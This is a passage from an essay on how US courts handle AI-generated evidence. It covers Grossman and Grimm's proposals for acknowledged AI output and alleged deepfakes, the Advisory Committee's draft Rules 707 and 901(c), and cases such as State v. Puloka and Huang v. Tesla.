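# Maura Grossman and Paul Grimm on how judges should handle acknowledged and unacknowledged AI-generated evidence

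## Two kinds of AI-generated evidence and the rules that apply to them

Maura Grossman and Paul Grimm argue that American judges need to handle two kinds of evidence generated by artificial intelligence (AI) differently. With acknowledged AI-generated evidence, both sides agree that an AI system made, analysed or altered an exhibit, but they dispute whether the result can be trusted. With unacknowledged AI-generated evidence, one side offers a recording, image or document as genuine and the other side calls it a deepfake, meaning a realistic fake made or altered with AI.

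Grossman is a lawyer and a research professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo. Grimm is a retired federal trial judge from Maryland and a professor at Duke Law School. They set out their full framework in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence*, published in the Columbia Science and Technology Law Review in 2025. Part of it comes from "Artificial Intelligence as Evidence", a 2021 article they wrote with Gordon Cormack, which urged judges to apply the standards for scientific expert testimony to AI output offered as evidence.

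Grossman and Grimm had partly worked out the distinction, but did not yet use the labels "acknowledged" and "unacknowledged", by the time of *AI in the Courts* (2024), a discussion in the journal Judicature with Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania. Grossman and Grimm predicted that parties would pass off AI-generated material as genuine and would also attack genuine material as deepfake. They expected such cases to need expensive forensic experts, and they saw a real risk that jurors would grow sceptical of all evidence. For openly AI-made evidence, they said the party offering it would have to prove the system valid, reliable and free of systemic bias, or the evidence would be excluded.

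### Four routes into court

Grossman and Grimm expect AI evidence to reach court in at least four ways. The first is a lawsuit over an AI decision, such as a rejected job applicant's claim that an employer's AI screening tool discriminates. The second is an expert witness's report which discloses that an AI tool did part of the analysis. The third is an exhibit that a party has enhanced with AI, as in State v. Puloka, a murder case in Washington State. The defence offered AI-sharpened versions of a bystander's smartphone video of the 2021 shooting, and in 2024 the judge refused to admit them. Forensic video analysts had not peer-reviewed the method or generally accepted it, and the defence's own expert admitted that he did not know how the AI was trained or whether anyone had tested its reliability. The fourth is an exhibit whose authenticity the parties dispute, such as a threatening voicemail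 that the supposed speaker denies leaving.

For the hiring tool, the expert's software and the sharpened video, the question is whether the court can trust the system. Nobody in Puloka denied that software had changed the footage. Courts have long faced this question about new scientific techniques, and AI mostly makes it harder because a system's workings may be a trade secret or too complicated for anyone to explain. Grossman and Grimm do not think this has to keep the evidence out. People take aspirin and board aeroplanes without understanding how either works, because somebody has tested them. A developer can likewise support an opaque system with independent testing, validation studies and peer review.

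Proof that an AI system is reliable does not help settle whether the voicemail is real. If the voicemail is genuine, there is no AI system to validate, and if it is a clone, good cloning software only makes the fraud more convincing. The court must determine whether this person left the message, using evidence from the phone, the file's metadata, witnesses and forensic examination.

The label "unacknowledged AI-generated evidence" is a little unfortunate, since it depends on what the parties say about an exhibit rather than how the exhibit was made. A real video falls into the category once the opposing side calls it a deepfake. One dispute can also involve both kinds of evidence. If an expert runs detection software on a disputed voicemail, the result is acknowledged AI evidence, and the software's reliability must also be proved.

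The federal judiciary divides AI-generated evidence in nearly the same way. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, separates acknowledged products of AI from deepfakes that are hard to detect. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the US Federal Rules of Evidence. His second category is narrower than Grossman and Grimm's because it covers exhibits that are fake, while theirs covers exhibits that someone says are fake. At the start of a dispute, a judge knows only that someone has called the exhibit fake.

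### A fake that people believed and real images that they did not

In December 2023, a recording went viral in which a suburban Maryland high school principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic comments. He received death threats and was placed on administrative leave under pressure from angry parents and teachers. He insisted through his union representative that the voice was not his. Months later, the email that had spread the recording was traced to a server connected to the school's athletic director, whose contract the school was not renewing. Forensic experts found traces of AI-generated content that a person had edited afterwards. The principal kept a job in the county system but lost his post at the school, and in January 2025 he sued. Grossman and Grimm report that some people stayed angry about the recording even though they knew it was fake.

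In the Pennsylvania case, police made the opposite mistake and took real pictures and videos for deepfakes. The images showed teenage cheerleaders drinking, vaping or partly or wholly undressed, and the girls said they were fake. In 2021 police arrested the mother of one of their rivals, whom they accused of sending the supposed deepfakes. Although the images were real, a court convicted her on three counts of misdemeanour harassment for five anonymous messages about three of the girls. By then she too had faced death threats and could not return to work, and she eventually sued the investigating officer, the county police and the district attorney.

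Neither story depends on a judge's ruling about an exhibit, so they are poor evidence of how often courts make such mistakes. Together, though, they illustrate two risks for judges. Admitting every plausible recording will sometimes let a fake count against a defendant, as it did against the principal in his school community. Excluding whatever somebody calls fake will keep out genuine evidence and reward people for lying about it, a reward that the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend" in 2018.

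### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

For now, judges settle both kinds of dispute with general rules that long predate deepfakes. Federal courts apply the Federal Rules of Evidence, and the states have their own rules, most of them similar. In these rules, the proponent is the party offering an exhibit and the opponent is the party objecting to it.

The first requirement is relevance. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, so even a weak clue is enough. Relevant evidence is admissible unless another rule or law excludes it.

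Rule 104 divides the work between judge and jury. Under Rule 104(a), the judge acts as gatekeeper, deciding whether a witness is qualified, whether a privilege protects a communication, and whether evidence is admissible. Where admissibility depends on a disputed fact, the judge must personally find that fact more likely true than not (the preponderance standard). The rule's text does not mention this standard, but the Supreme Court confirmed it in 1987.

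Rule 104(b) covers evidence that is relevant only if some further fact is true, and it gives the judge a much smaller role. Grossman and Grimm give the example of a defamation suit in which Party A offers an email, apparently from Party B, that accuses A of embezzling from an employer. B says that someone else forged it. The email tends to prove the defamation if B wrote it and is irrelevant otherwise. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury *could* find that B more likely than not wrote it. If so, the jury normally sees the email and decides for itself who wrote it.

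It is easy to lose the difference, because the words "more likely than not" turn up in both tests. Suppose the judge privately puts the chance that B wrote the email at 30 per cent, but thinks that sensible jurors could believe A's witnesses. Under Rule 104(b) the email goes to the jury. If the same question fell under Rule 104(a), the judge would exclude it. (Grossman and Grimm themselves at one point describe the test for authenticity simply as a "preponderance" standard, though their longer account of the judge's task is careful.)

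Authentication, which means showing that an exhibit is what its proponent says it is, works like the email example. Rule 901(a) requires only evidence "sufficient to support a finding" of authenticity, so this is called the sufficiency standard. Rule 901(b) gives examples of how to meet it, such as testimony from a witness who has first-hand knowledge of the exhibit or recognises a voice. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the proponent may show that a process or system produces an accurate result.

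A person who knows the defendant's voice can authenticate a voicemail by recognising it, and a decent clone of the voice would pass as easily as a real recording. The opponent can answer with a forensic expert, but if reasonable jurors could side with either party, the jury decides whether the voicemail is authentic. The judge instructs jurors to disregard it if they conclude that it is fake.

Under Rule 403, the judge may also keep relevant evidence from the jury if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time *substantially* outweigh its probative value, that is, how much it helps to prove a fact. Because all evidence hurts someone's case, the prejudice has to be unfair, meaning that it draws jurors towards a decision on an improper basis, commonly an emotional one. The word "substantially" favours admission and makes the most important exhibits the hardest to exclude. A recorded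 threat, for example, would be powerful proof if genuine, so the opponent has to show correspondingly greater prejudice.

Expert testimony faces a stricter screen. Under Rule 702 the proponent must persuade the judge, by a preponderance, that

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury,
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data,
- it comes from reliable principles and methods, and
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

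The rule did not include the preponderance wording until December 2023. Furman explains that it was added because many courts had been treating these requirements as matters of weight for the jury. To assess reliability, judges usually turn to factors from Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. They consider whether the method can be or has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it.

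General acceptance was once the whole test, under Frye v. United States, a 1923 appeals court decision. About a quarter of the states still use that test. The judge in Puloka applied it, which is why the views of forensic video analysts mattered so much in that case.

The rules demand far more of an expert's AI analysis than of an alleged deepfake. The judge must find the analysis reliable before the jury hears it. The contested voicemail needs only enough support for a jury to find it genuine, even though it may do more damage if the jury gets it wrong. Rule 702, the stricter rule, is about witnesses, and Furman points out that it does not clearly cover AI output offered without an expert, for instance by someone who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system.

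Grossman and Grimm have proposed amending Rule 901(b)(9) for acknowledged AI evidence and adding a new Rule 901(c) for alleged deepfakes. The Advisory Committee has been working on a new Rule 707 and a different Rule 901(c).

### How a federal rule changes

None of these proposals is law, and the procedure for making them law, which rests on the Rules Enabling Act of 1934, is slow by design. U.S. Courts' *How the Rulemaking Process Works* describes the steps. An advisory committee considers a suggestion and, if it likes the idea, asks a senior body, the Standing Committee, for permission to publish a draft for public comment. The advisory committee then drops the draft, revises it or sends it to the Standing Committee. The Standing Committee, the Judicial Conference (the judiciary's policy-making body) and the Supreme Court must each approve it. The Court issues new rules before 1 May, and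 they take effect no earlier than 1 December of the same year, unless Congress passes a law to reject, change or delay them.

Much of the delay comes from the rulemaking schedule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Promulgating Procedural Rules For the United States District Courts*, public comment lasts six months and the Judicial Conference normally votes in September. A draft that misses one September therefore generally waits for the next.

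A pending change to Rule 104 shows how long rulemaking takes. In May 2026 Furman's committee voted unanimously to propose writing the preponderance standard into Rule 104(a) and replacing Rule 104(b)'s test with a simpler one, whether the jury could reasonably find the evidence relevant at all. Rule 901(a) has its own wording, so the low bar for authentication would not change. Comments opened on 14 August 2026 and close on 15 February 2027, according to U.S. Courts. Even if nobody objects, on the usual schedule the Judicial Conference would vote in September 2027, the Supreme Court would issue its order by the end of April 2028, and the rule would take effect on 1 December 2028.

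U.S. Courts says a suggestion usually takes two to three years to become a rule, whereas Grossman and Grimm put the minimum at three years and think five or six is more common. The longer estimate seems more accurate for AI. In 2025 they thought new evidence rules on AI could arrive in 2027 at the earliest and more realistically in 2029. By May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put Rule 707, in any form, more than three years away. Until then judges have to use the existing rules, which Grossman and Grimm believe can cover both kinds of evidence, though less easily where one side alleges a deepfake.

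## Acknowledged AI evidence: showing that the system is valid and reliable

Grossman and Grimm think most courts already have the tools to deal with an exhibit that everyone agrees came from an AI system. Their main complaint is that the word "accurate" in Rule 901(b)(9) is too vague to guide a judge. The rule lets a party authenticate the output of a process or system by showing that it "produces an accurate result". Grimm likes to point out that even a broken watch is accurate twice a day. He and Grossman would have judges ask about validity, reliability and bias instead.

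### Validity, reliability and bias

A system is valid if it measures or predicts what it is meant to. A scale, unlike a ruler, is a valid measure of weight. A system is reliable if it does its job consistently under similar circumstances, so a person who steps on a scale twice in one morning should see nearly the same figure. A stopped watch is right twice a day, but nobody can tell when without another watch. Consistency alone is not enough either, because a scale can consistently read three kilos too heavy.

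Bias is a systematic distortion caused by something that should not affect the result. In everyday use, the word also means unfairness towards a person or group, and with AI the two meanings often overlap.

Grossman and Grimm pay particular attention to error rates, because a system can make two kinds of error. A false positive reports something that is not there, and a false negative misses something that is. Suppose two face-matching programs each make 50 mistakes in 1,000 comparisons, of which 100 are true matches. If one program's mistakes are all false positives, it reports 150 matches, and a third of them are wrong. If the other's are all false negatives, it reports only 50 matches, and all of them are right. Both programs have an error rate of 5 per cent, so a defendant whom the software has matched also needs to know how many of its mistakes are false positives.

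Their real example is COMPAS, software that many states use in pre-trial release, sentencing and parole decisions to predict whether a person charged with or convicted of a crime will offend again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black people as likely reoffenders about twice as often as white people, and made the opposite error about twice as often for white people. Other researchers reanalysed the data and found no evidence of racial bias. Grossman and Grimm think the dispute shows how hard bias is to measure, since neither the public nor scientists agree on what makes an algorithm fair. A judge can at least insist on seeing the rates of both errors for each group.

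To answer these questions under the existing rules, Grossman and Grimm would have judges "borrow" from Rule 702 and the Daubert factors. Rule 102 requires courts to interpret the evidence rules to promote the development of evidence law, and AI output is inherently technical. A judge applying Rule 901(b)(9) would therefore use the Daubert factors to assess the AI system itself.

### The enhanced video in State v. Puloka

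In Puloka, the defence could not answer such questions. The defendant faced three counts of murder, and a bystander's smartphone video of the shooting had low resolution, motion blur, fuzzy images and blocky edges. The defence expert used an AI video-editing tool to "intelligently scale up the video", which increased the resolution, sharpened objects and smoothed their edges.

Increasing the resolution of a finished video means adding picture detail that the phone did not record. That detail might match what was in front of the camera or only look plausible, and jurors cannot tell which by looking. Somebody therefore had to show that the tool added accurate detail to footage like this. The defence expert knew nothing about the tool's training or testing and could not explain how it worked.

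The State objected under Frye, and the method failed that test because forensic video analysts had not accepted it. Puloka was a case of first impression in one state trial court, under a test that most states have dropped, so it does not bind many judges. The defence would probably have done no better under Daubert, because it had no testing, peer review or error rate to offer. Even if analysts had generally accepted the tool, meeting the Frye test would not have shown that it suited the footage, which could have been too dark or blurred for it to handle.

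### The proposed amendment to Rule 901(b)(9)

Grossman and Grimm's amendment would cover that situation. It has three parts:

- For any item that a process or system generates, the proponent describes the process and shows that it produces "a valid and reliable result", where the present rule has "an accurate result".
- If the proponent acknowledges that AI generated the item, the proponent also describes the training data and the software or program.
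- For the same AI-generated item, the proponent also shows that the data and software "produced valid and reliable results in this instance".

The change from "accurate" would apply to every machine, from a speed camera to a chatbot. The clause on training data matters because a system trained on one kind of example may do badly on another, although developers often treat the data as a trade secret. The words "in this instance" serve the same purpose as Rule 702's last requirement, that the expert has properly applied a sound method to the case. The defence in Puloka would not have met the training data requirement.

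Oddly, the amendment does not mention bias, though Grossman and Grimm treat it as one of the three things a judge must consider. A court would have to address bias by examining the training data, or by treating uneven error rates across groups as a failure of validity.

The amendment would also be optional. Rule 901(b) is a list of examples, and a party may authenticate an exhibit in some other way, such as through a witness who knows what it is. Grossman and Grimm count this as an advantage, because the amendment would give lawyers a "recipe" they could be sure was sufficient while leaving them free to try something else. They concede that judges and lawyers could probably manage without the amendment.

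Because parties would be free to authenticate AI evidence in other ways, however, a party with an untested system will look for an easier one. The amendment would also be part of Rule 901, which has a low sufficiency standard. Grossman and Grimm borrow Daubert's questions, but their text does not require the judge to be personally persuaded by the answers.

### The Advisory Committee's Rule 707

The Advisory Committee considered the amendment but did not pursue it. At its November 2024 meeting it decided to develop its own rule, and it published draft Rule 707 for comment on 15 August 2025. The draft applied when a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert witness and Rule 702 would have governed the same conclusion from a human witness. The judge could admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

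The Committee wanted to stop parties from avoiding Rule 702 by not calling an expert. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, gave the Committee an example involving Cellebrite, a company whose tools copy data from phones. A plain copy of a phone's contents may not need an expert. But if someone feeds the contents into an AI tool that infers who is connected to whom, the result is an opinion. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, said at the same meeting that a judge could currently admit such an opinion through a lay witness without any Rule 702 scrutiny.

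The draft drew much criticism. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) reported scepticism at the hearing on 15 January 2026, where five witnesses testified. A second hearing two weeks later brought the most extensive opposition yet, though Overley (2026), in *Attacks Haven't Killed Judiciary's AI Rule, May Strengthen It*, thought the criticism constructive. According to the minutes attached to Furman's May 2026 report, 59 written comments had arrived by the February deadline. Only three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with revisions and 27 opposed it.

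Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, complained that it covered "every type of machine imaginable", including household appliances and phones. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay, quotes that comment and one from the New York City Bar Association, which pointed out that the same computer can produce both plain data and inferences.

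Other critics feared that by setting out how AI evidence could come in without an expert, the rule might encourage parties to do without one. The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative public-interest law firm, shared the Committee's aim but argued in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the wording would lead courts to admit more unreliable testimony. Some objected to the link with Rule 702. One submission in a hearing packet from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) argued that judges should not have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" to fit models and algorithms.

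There was also a dispute about whether the problem exists yet. The Department of Justice told the Committee that it would rather have no Rule 707, and that parties offering AI evidence without an expert were still only an anticipated problem. It thought judges could already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar replied that parties were already doing this, especially in criminal cases, and Owens said that federal defenders were seeing it. Each side's view suits its position in court, since prosecutors would often have to meet the new requirements and defenders would benefit from them. Still, the defenders were describing cases that had already arisen, and a gap in the rules matters to the people in those cases even if there are few of them.

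### The 2026 redraft and its fate

In May 2026 the Committee considered three redrafts. One required an expert to establish that the evidence was reliable, and another required the expert to testify at trial as well. Members preferred a middle version, which ordinarily required the proponent to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation studies.

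This version replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "a product of artificial intelligence" and takes its definition of AI from a 2020 federal statute. It drops the exemption for simple instruments and spells out Rule 702's requirements instead of referring to them. The proponent would have to give reasonable notice. The rule would not apply to facts beyond reasonable dispute, such as distances on Google Maps, which courts already accept without proof.

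In the draft Note that accompanies the rule, the Committee lists what judges should consider, and much of it would please Grossman and Grimm. Judges should ask

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case,
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances,
- whether independent evaluators have had access to it,
- whether others can reproduce or audit its output, and
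- whether the opponent has received enough information about how it works.

If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result. The proponent may overcome this with an expert who describes how the system was trained and with studies showing a low error rate. This approach is stricter than Grossman and Grimm's comparison with aspirin suggests, but it still allows evidence from an opaque system that has done well in tests.

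The changes were large enough to require another round of public comment, which the Committee decided not to start. It agreed unanimously to discuss the middle version at a small conference during its autumn meeting, with one panel of AI experts and another of civil and criminal litigators. The conference was scheduled for 15 October 2026 in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026). According to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a paper from Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, the agenda included whether the rule was necessary.

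The outlook for Rule 707 is poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, amid worries about burdens on litigators, the pace of rulemaking and how to define AI. If the Committee revives the rule, it cannot take effect before December 2029.

### Authentication or reliability?

The drafting reflects a disagreement about whether a machine's trustworthiness is a question of authentication or reliability. A judge who thinks a face-matching program is probably unreliable may still have to let the jury see the match if the question is one of authentication, but must exclude it if the question is one of reliability, as under Rules 702 and 707.

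In its draft Note, the Committee answers that evidence that qualifies under Rule 702 or 707 automatically meets the lower standard of Rule 901(b)(9), but "satisfying Rule 901(b)(9) does not suffice for admissibility". Grossman and Grimm's approach would therefore satisfy the authentication rule but would not be enough to make AI output admissible.

Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, goes further and would repeal Rule 901(b)(9). The other examples in Rule 901(b) are ways of showing that a particular letter, recording or picture is what someone claims, while this one is about a system that can generate any number of them. Daniel Capra, the Committee's reporter, who prepares its drafts and memoranda, agreed that the provision confuses authenticity with reliability, but he advised against repeal because courts may need it for simple devices such as electric scales and blood pressure machines.

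Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, would apply the hearsay rule instead. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of his forthcoming article. Bellin agrees with the Committee that the gap concerns witnesses who are not experts, such as a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the culprit. If a person had told the officer this, the hearsay rule would generally exclude it, and Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. The rule's many exceptions would then let some AI statements in. Furman's committee thought hearsay a poor fit because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

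Federal courts often mix authenticity and reliability together. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* covers 19 federal opinions on the provision from January 2020 to April 2026. In a dispute over screenshots of a roof, a Louisiana court relied on an earlier ruling that required proof of Google Earth's "reliability and accuracy", although authenticity required only proof that the pictures came from Google Earth. A Mississippi court refused to treat a UPS truck's tracking data as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. In New York, a judge declined to admit spreadsheets of encrypted messages wholesale because the government's certificate did not establish their origins or reliability.

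These rulings give Grossman and Grimm some support. Judges who read "accurate" already ask about reliability, and the wording "valid and reliable" would make it clearer what they should ask. But the party offering the evidence had used Rule 901(b)(9) in only two of the 19 cases. Thirteen opinions mentioned the simpler method of calling a witness with knowledge, which requires no proof that the machine works properly. Because Rule 901(b)(9) is optional, parties may not use it however well Grossman and Grimm word it. The sample is small and leaves out uncontested uses that never reached a written opinion. Only the New York spreadsheets involved AI, which had allegedly decrypted and organised the messages.

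The Committee has the better argument on the main disagreement. Rule 702 makes the judge decide whether a human expert's conclusions are reliable, and that question is no easier for jurors when the conclusions come from a program without an expert. Grossman and Grimm's tests are still the right ones, and the Committee's list largely repeats them, but the judge should use them to decide whether the program's conclusions are reliable and admit the evidence only if they are.

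Even so, the essay recommends keeping Rule 901(b)(9) for now. Because the redrafted Rule 707 covers only AI, repealing 901(b)(9) could leave other computer data with no reliability check when a lay witness presents it. In 2025, for example, a federal appeals court accepted testimony about stolen mail from a witness who had tracked it with an Apple AirTag but did not know how the device worked internally.

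## Alleged deepfakes: what the judge decides and what the jury sees

Grossman and Grimm think the existing rules work less well when one side calls an exhibit a deepfake. They illustrate the problem with a threatening voicemail that the plaintiff says the defendant left. The defendant says somebody took a sample of his voice, perhaps from YouTube, fed it into a cloning application and typed in the threat.

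### The "catch 22"

Testimony from a witness who knows the defendant's voice is enough to authenticate a threatening voicemail. If the defendant's forensic expert has found signs of cloning, the jurors resolve the dispute under Rule 104(b). They hear the voicemail and must disregard it if they decide it is probably fake.

Grossman and Grimm call this a "catch 22" because the jurors must hear the voicemail to decide whether they may consider it. Once they have heard what sounds like the defendant making a threat, they may be unable to put it out of their minds, even if the expert convinces them it is fake.

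In 2026, a federal court in Virginia dealt with a very similar recording in Burnley v. Valentin, a suit to enforce a settlement agreement. The plaintiff offered a recorded phone call, and the defendant called it a deepfake. After a hearing, the court accepted the recording because a witness who knew the defendant's voice had identified it. Daniel Capra, reporter to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, criticises the result in a memo for the committee's May 2026 meeting. He points out that deepfakes are a problem precisely because they can fool people who know the voice.

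### Weighing prejudice first

Grossman and Grimm find a partial remedy in two cases that did not involve fakes. In Huddleston v. United States (1988), prosecutors offered evidence that the defendant had sold stolen televisions. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge did not have to be personally convinced that the televisions were stolen, as long as a jury could find that they were. The judge could still exclude the evidence under Rule 403 if its unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its probative value. In Johnson v. Elk Lake School District (2002), a federal appeals court took the same approach to evidence of an alleged earlier sexual assault.

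By analogy, the judge in the voicemail case could apply Rule 403 before the jury hears the recording. The judge could exclude it if the threat is shocking and the defendant has good evidence of voice cloning.

Grossman and Grimm doubt that this is enough. Another court could decide that cases about past misconduct do not govern disputed recordings. Even a judge who follows those cases must apply a test that strongly favours admission, especially for important exhibits. Alleged deepfakes will often be important, since people have little reason to forge a recording that proves nothing.

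### Two draft rules and the case for waiting

Grossman and Grimm therefore proposed a new Rule 901(c). In October 2024 Capra drafted a version that kept their first step and replaced their second. The Committee has been refining that version since, though it could instead leave the rules unchanged.

| | What the opponent must show | What the proponent must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grossman and Grimm's Rule 901(c) | A jury could reasonably find that someone used AI to fabricate or alter the exhibit | Its probative value outweighs its prejudicial effect |
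| The Committee's working draft | A jury could reasonably find that someone used generative AI to fabricate it, in whole or in part | It is more likely than not authentic |
| Existing rules | Nothing, though the opponent may dispute authenticity before the jury | A jury could reasonably find it authentic |

Under either draft, the expert's evidence of cloning would get the defendant past the first step. Under the Committee's draft, the plaintiff's witness identifying the voice would then ordinarily not be enough, and the judge would want stronger evidence, such as phone records or an examination of the device. If the judge admitted the voicemail, the defendant could still tell the jury that it was fake. Members compared this to a confession that a defendant says the police coerced, where the judge rules first and the defendant may raise the issue again at trial. The Committee's draft therefore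 limits the catch-22 to recordings that a judge thinks are probably genuine.

In 2023, law professor Rebecca Delfino argued that the judge rather than the jury should decide whether an alleged deepfake is authentic.

Those who argued for waiting at the May 2026 meeting were mainly the Department of Justice and several members, according to the minutes attached to Furman's report. They said that courts have long dealt with forgeries and that offering fabricated evidence is already a crime. The Department also feared that a special rule would encourage deepfake claims, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. The federal public defender on the Committee wanted to publish the draft. Some members thought it would help prosecutors too, because a defendant would need evidence to trigger the extra inquiry.

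Punishment deters some people. In 2025, a California judge threw out Mendones v. Cushman and Wakefield after the plaintiffs submitted deepfake videos of a witness. But those fakes were crude, with robotic speech and lips that did not match the words. The judge was also suspicious of other exhibits but said the court lacked the time, money and technical expertise to check them.

The argument from old forgeries also leaves out the main weakness of existing law, which is that Rule 901 does not require judges to assess a credible deepfake claim, even though they may be capable of doing so.

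The Committee's draft has its own weakness because it covers only generative AI. Judge James Dever, who chairs the Standing Committee, asked why other forgeries should face a different test. Furman suggested that the rule might cover all fakes, which would avoid the need to define generative AI, but Capra objected that this would unsettle the law on matters such as social media posts. Limiting the rule to generative AI could be awkward in practice, because a person who knows that a recording is fake may not know what software the forger used.

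### Can a judge weigh a recording without deciding whether it is real?

The choice between the two drafts depends on what "probative value" means when the exhibit may be fake. The voicemail is powerful proof if it is genuine, but a clone would prove nothing against the defendant and could only mislead.

On one reading of Grossman and Grimm's test, the judge weighs the recording of the threat as if it were genuine. Its probative value is then very high, and it causes little *unfair* prejudice, because a real threat ought to count against the person who made it. Read this way, the test would admit almost every important recording, including fake ones.

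A judge who does not make that assumption has to estimate the chance that the recording is genuine. Call that chance *p*, the value of the recording if genuine *V*, and the harm it would do if fake *H*. In a simple model, probative value outweighs prejudice when *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently when

*p* > *H* / (*V* + *H*).

If *V* and *H* are equal, the recording is admitted when *p* is above one half, which is the Committee's test. If a fake would do twice as much harm as a genuine recording would do good, *p* must be above two thirds. If it would do half as much harm, *p* need only be above one third. No judge can measure these quantities, but the model shows that under Grossman and Grimm's test, as under the Committee's, the judge must still assess how likely the recording is to be authentic. The difference is that their threshold varies from case to case.

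A moving threshold has some merit, because a judge should be surer that a recording is authentic if it would enrage the jury while proving little. But under the Committee's draft, a judge could still use Rule 403 to exclude that recording. Grossman and Grimm's test could also admit a recording that the judge thinks is probably fake, on the ground that it would be very valuable if it were real, and that is hard to defend.

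*The Problem of Deepfakes and AI-Generated Evidence*, an article from the electronic-discovery organisation EDRM, says that Capra "did not like" Grossman and Grimm's version. In his October 2024 memo, he defended his own by arguing that a credible showing of fakery should raise the standard for authenticity, and that the natural higher standard is a preponderance of the evidence. He acknowledged that this would treat alleged deepfakes differently from every other authenticity dispute, but argued that the difference was justified because deepfakes are so hard to detect.

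Grossman and Grimm reply in a footnote that Capra's draft is a significant improvement on the current rules, but they object that it leaves judges to work out for themselves whether an exhibit is authentic. They argue that judges are no better than other laypeople at spotting fakes, and that experts may not be available. They say a balancing test would let the judge consider all the circumstances, including whether other admissible evidence corroborates the exhibit.

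The reply is not very convincing. Corroboration matters mainly because it makes the recording more likely to be real, so a judge who relies on it is already deciding authenticity. A judge applying the Committee's draft could consider corroboration just as easily. Rule 104(a) even allows the judge to use evidence that would be inadmissible at trial.

Grossman and Grimm also recommend their test because judges already know it. They took it from Rule 609(a)(1)(B), under which prosecutors may use certain past convictions to attack the credibility of a defendant who testifies at their own criminal trial only if the probative value outweighs the prejudice. In May 2026, however, the Committee voted 7–2 to recommend tightening that rule to require that probative value *substantially* outweigh prejudice. It had found that many courts were misapplying the present test and admitting inflammatory convictions,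 or convictions for crimes similar to the one charged. If judges have trouble applying the test to convictions that are undoubtedly real, it seems a poor model for recordings that may be fake.

The catch-22 would remain under the pending change to Rule 104(b). The change would drop the idea of "conditional relevance" (evidence that matters only if a further fact is true), which Grossman and Grimm rely on in their account of the voicemail. But the low standard in Rule 901(a) would stay, and the jurors would still have to hear the message.

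### Why a bare claim of fakery should fail

Both drafts require the opponent to produce some evidence first, and Huang v. Tesla illustrates why. An Apple engineer died when his Tesla, driving on Autopilot, hit a highway barrier. His family sued and relied on Elon Musk's statement at a 2016 conference that two Tesla models could already drive "with greater safety than a person". Although videos of the conference were online, Tesla's lawyers suggested that the statement could be a deepfake because Musk is so famous.

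In 2023 the California judge refused to let public figures avoid responsibility for their words in this way, and ordered Musk to give a deposition, answering questions under oath before trial. If fame alone could cast doubt on a recording, the people recorded most often would be the hardest to hold to what they said, which is a plain example of the liar's dividend. Defendants in at least two prosecutions over the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol tried a similar argument about video evidence.

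Courts do not always require evidence of a deepfake before doubting a video. In February 2026 New York's highest court ruled 4–3, in a family case called Matter of M.S., that a party had not properly authenticated videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The videos showed the real room and its furniture, but the majority observed that forgers build on real details and that a man who had held the videos was good with technology. One dissenting judge objected that nobody had offered evidence of a deepfake, and quoted the federal draft as a more sensible approach. The dissent has the stronger argument, because a rule that treats technical skill as grounds for suspicion would put many genuine videos in doubt.

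The harder problem is how much evidence the opponent needs. Furman thought that a defendant might clear the first step fairly easily, for instance by swearing that he was not the person in a video. Capra answered that a simple claim would not be enough, and that the judge would have to find the defendant's statement sufficient. Elizabeth Shapiro, representing the Department of Justice, had the opposite worry and asked how anyone could show fabrication if deepfakes are undetectable. Capra suggested looking at which device the file came from, or whether it fits naturally among other, genuine files.

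A party can also exploit the liar's dividend by telling jurors that nobody can believe recordings any more. The Committee's draft Note says that judges can already exclude evidence offered only to make this point and can stop lawyers from arguing it without foundation. Judges do not always do so. In State v. Amyda, an Iowa sexual abuse case, the appeals court found nothing to support the defendant's claim that a video was fake, yet he had been free to make the claim throughout his trial. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes similar guidance for Canadian judges, who should neither accept such a claim merely because the technology exists nor dismiss it without consideration.

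### Can jurors disregard a fake?

Grossman and Grimm argue that the catch-22 matters because jurors cannot forget a recording, even after deciding it is fake. They rely partly on two psychology experiments that predate deepfakes.

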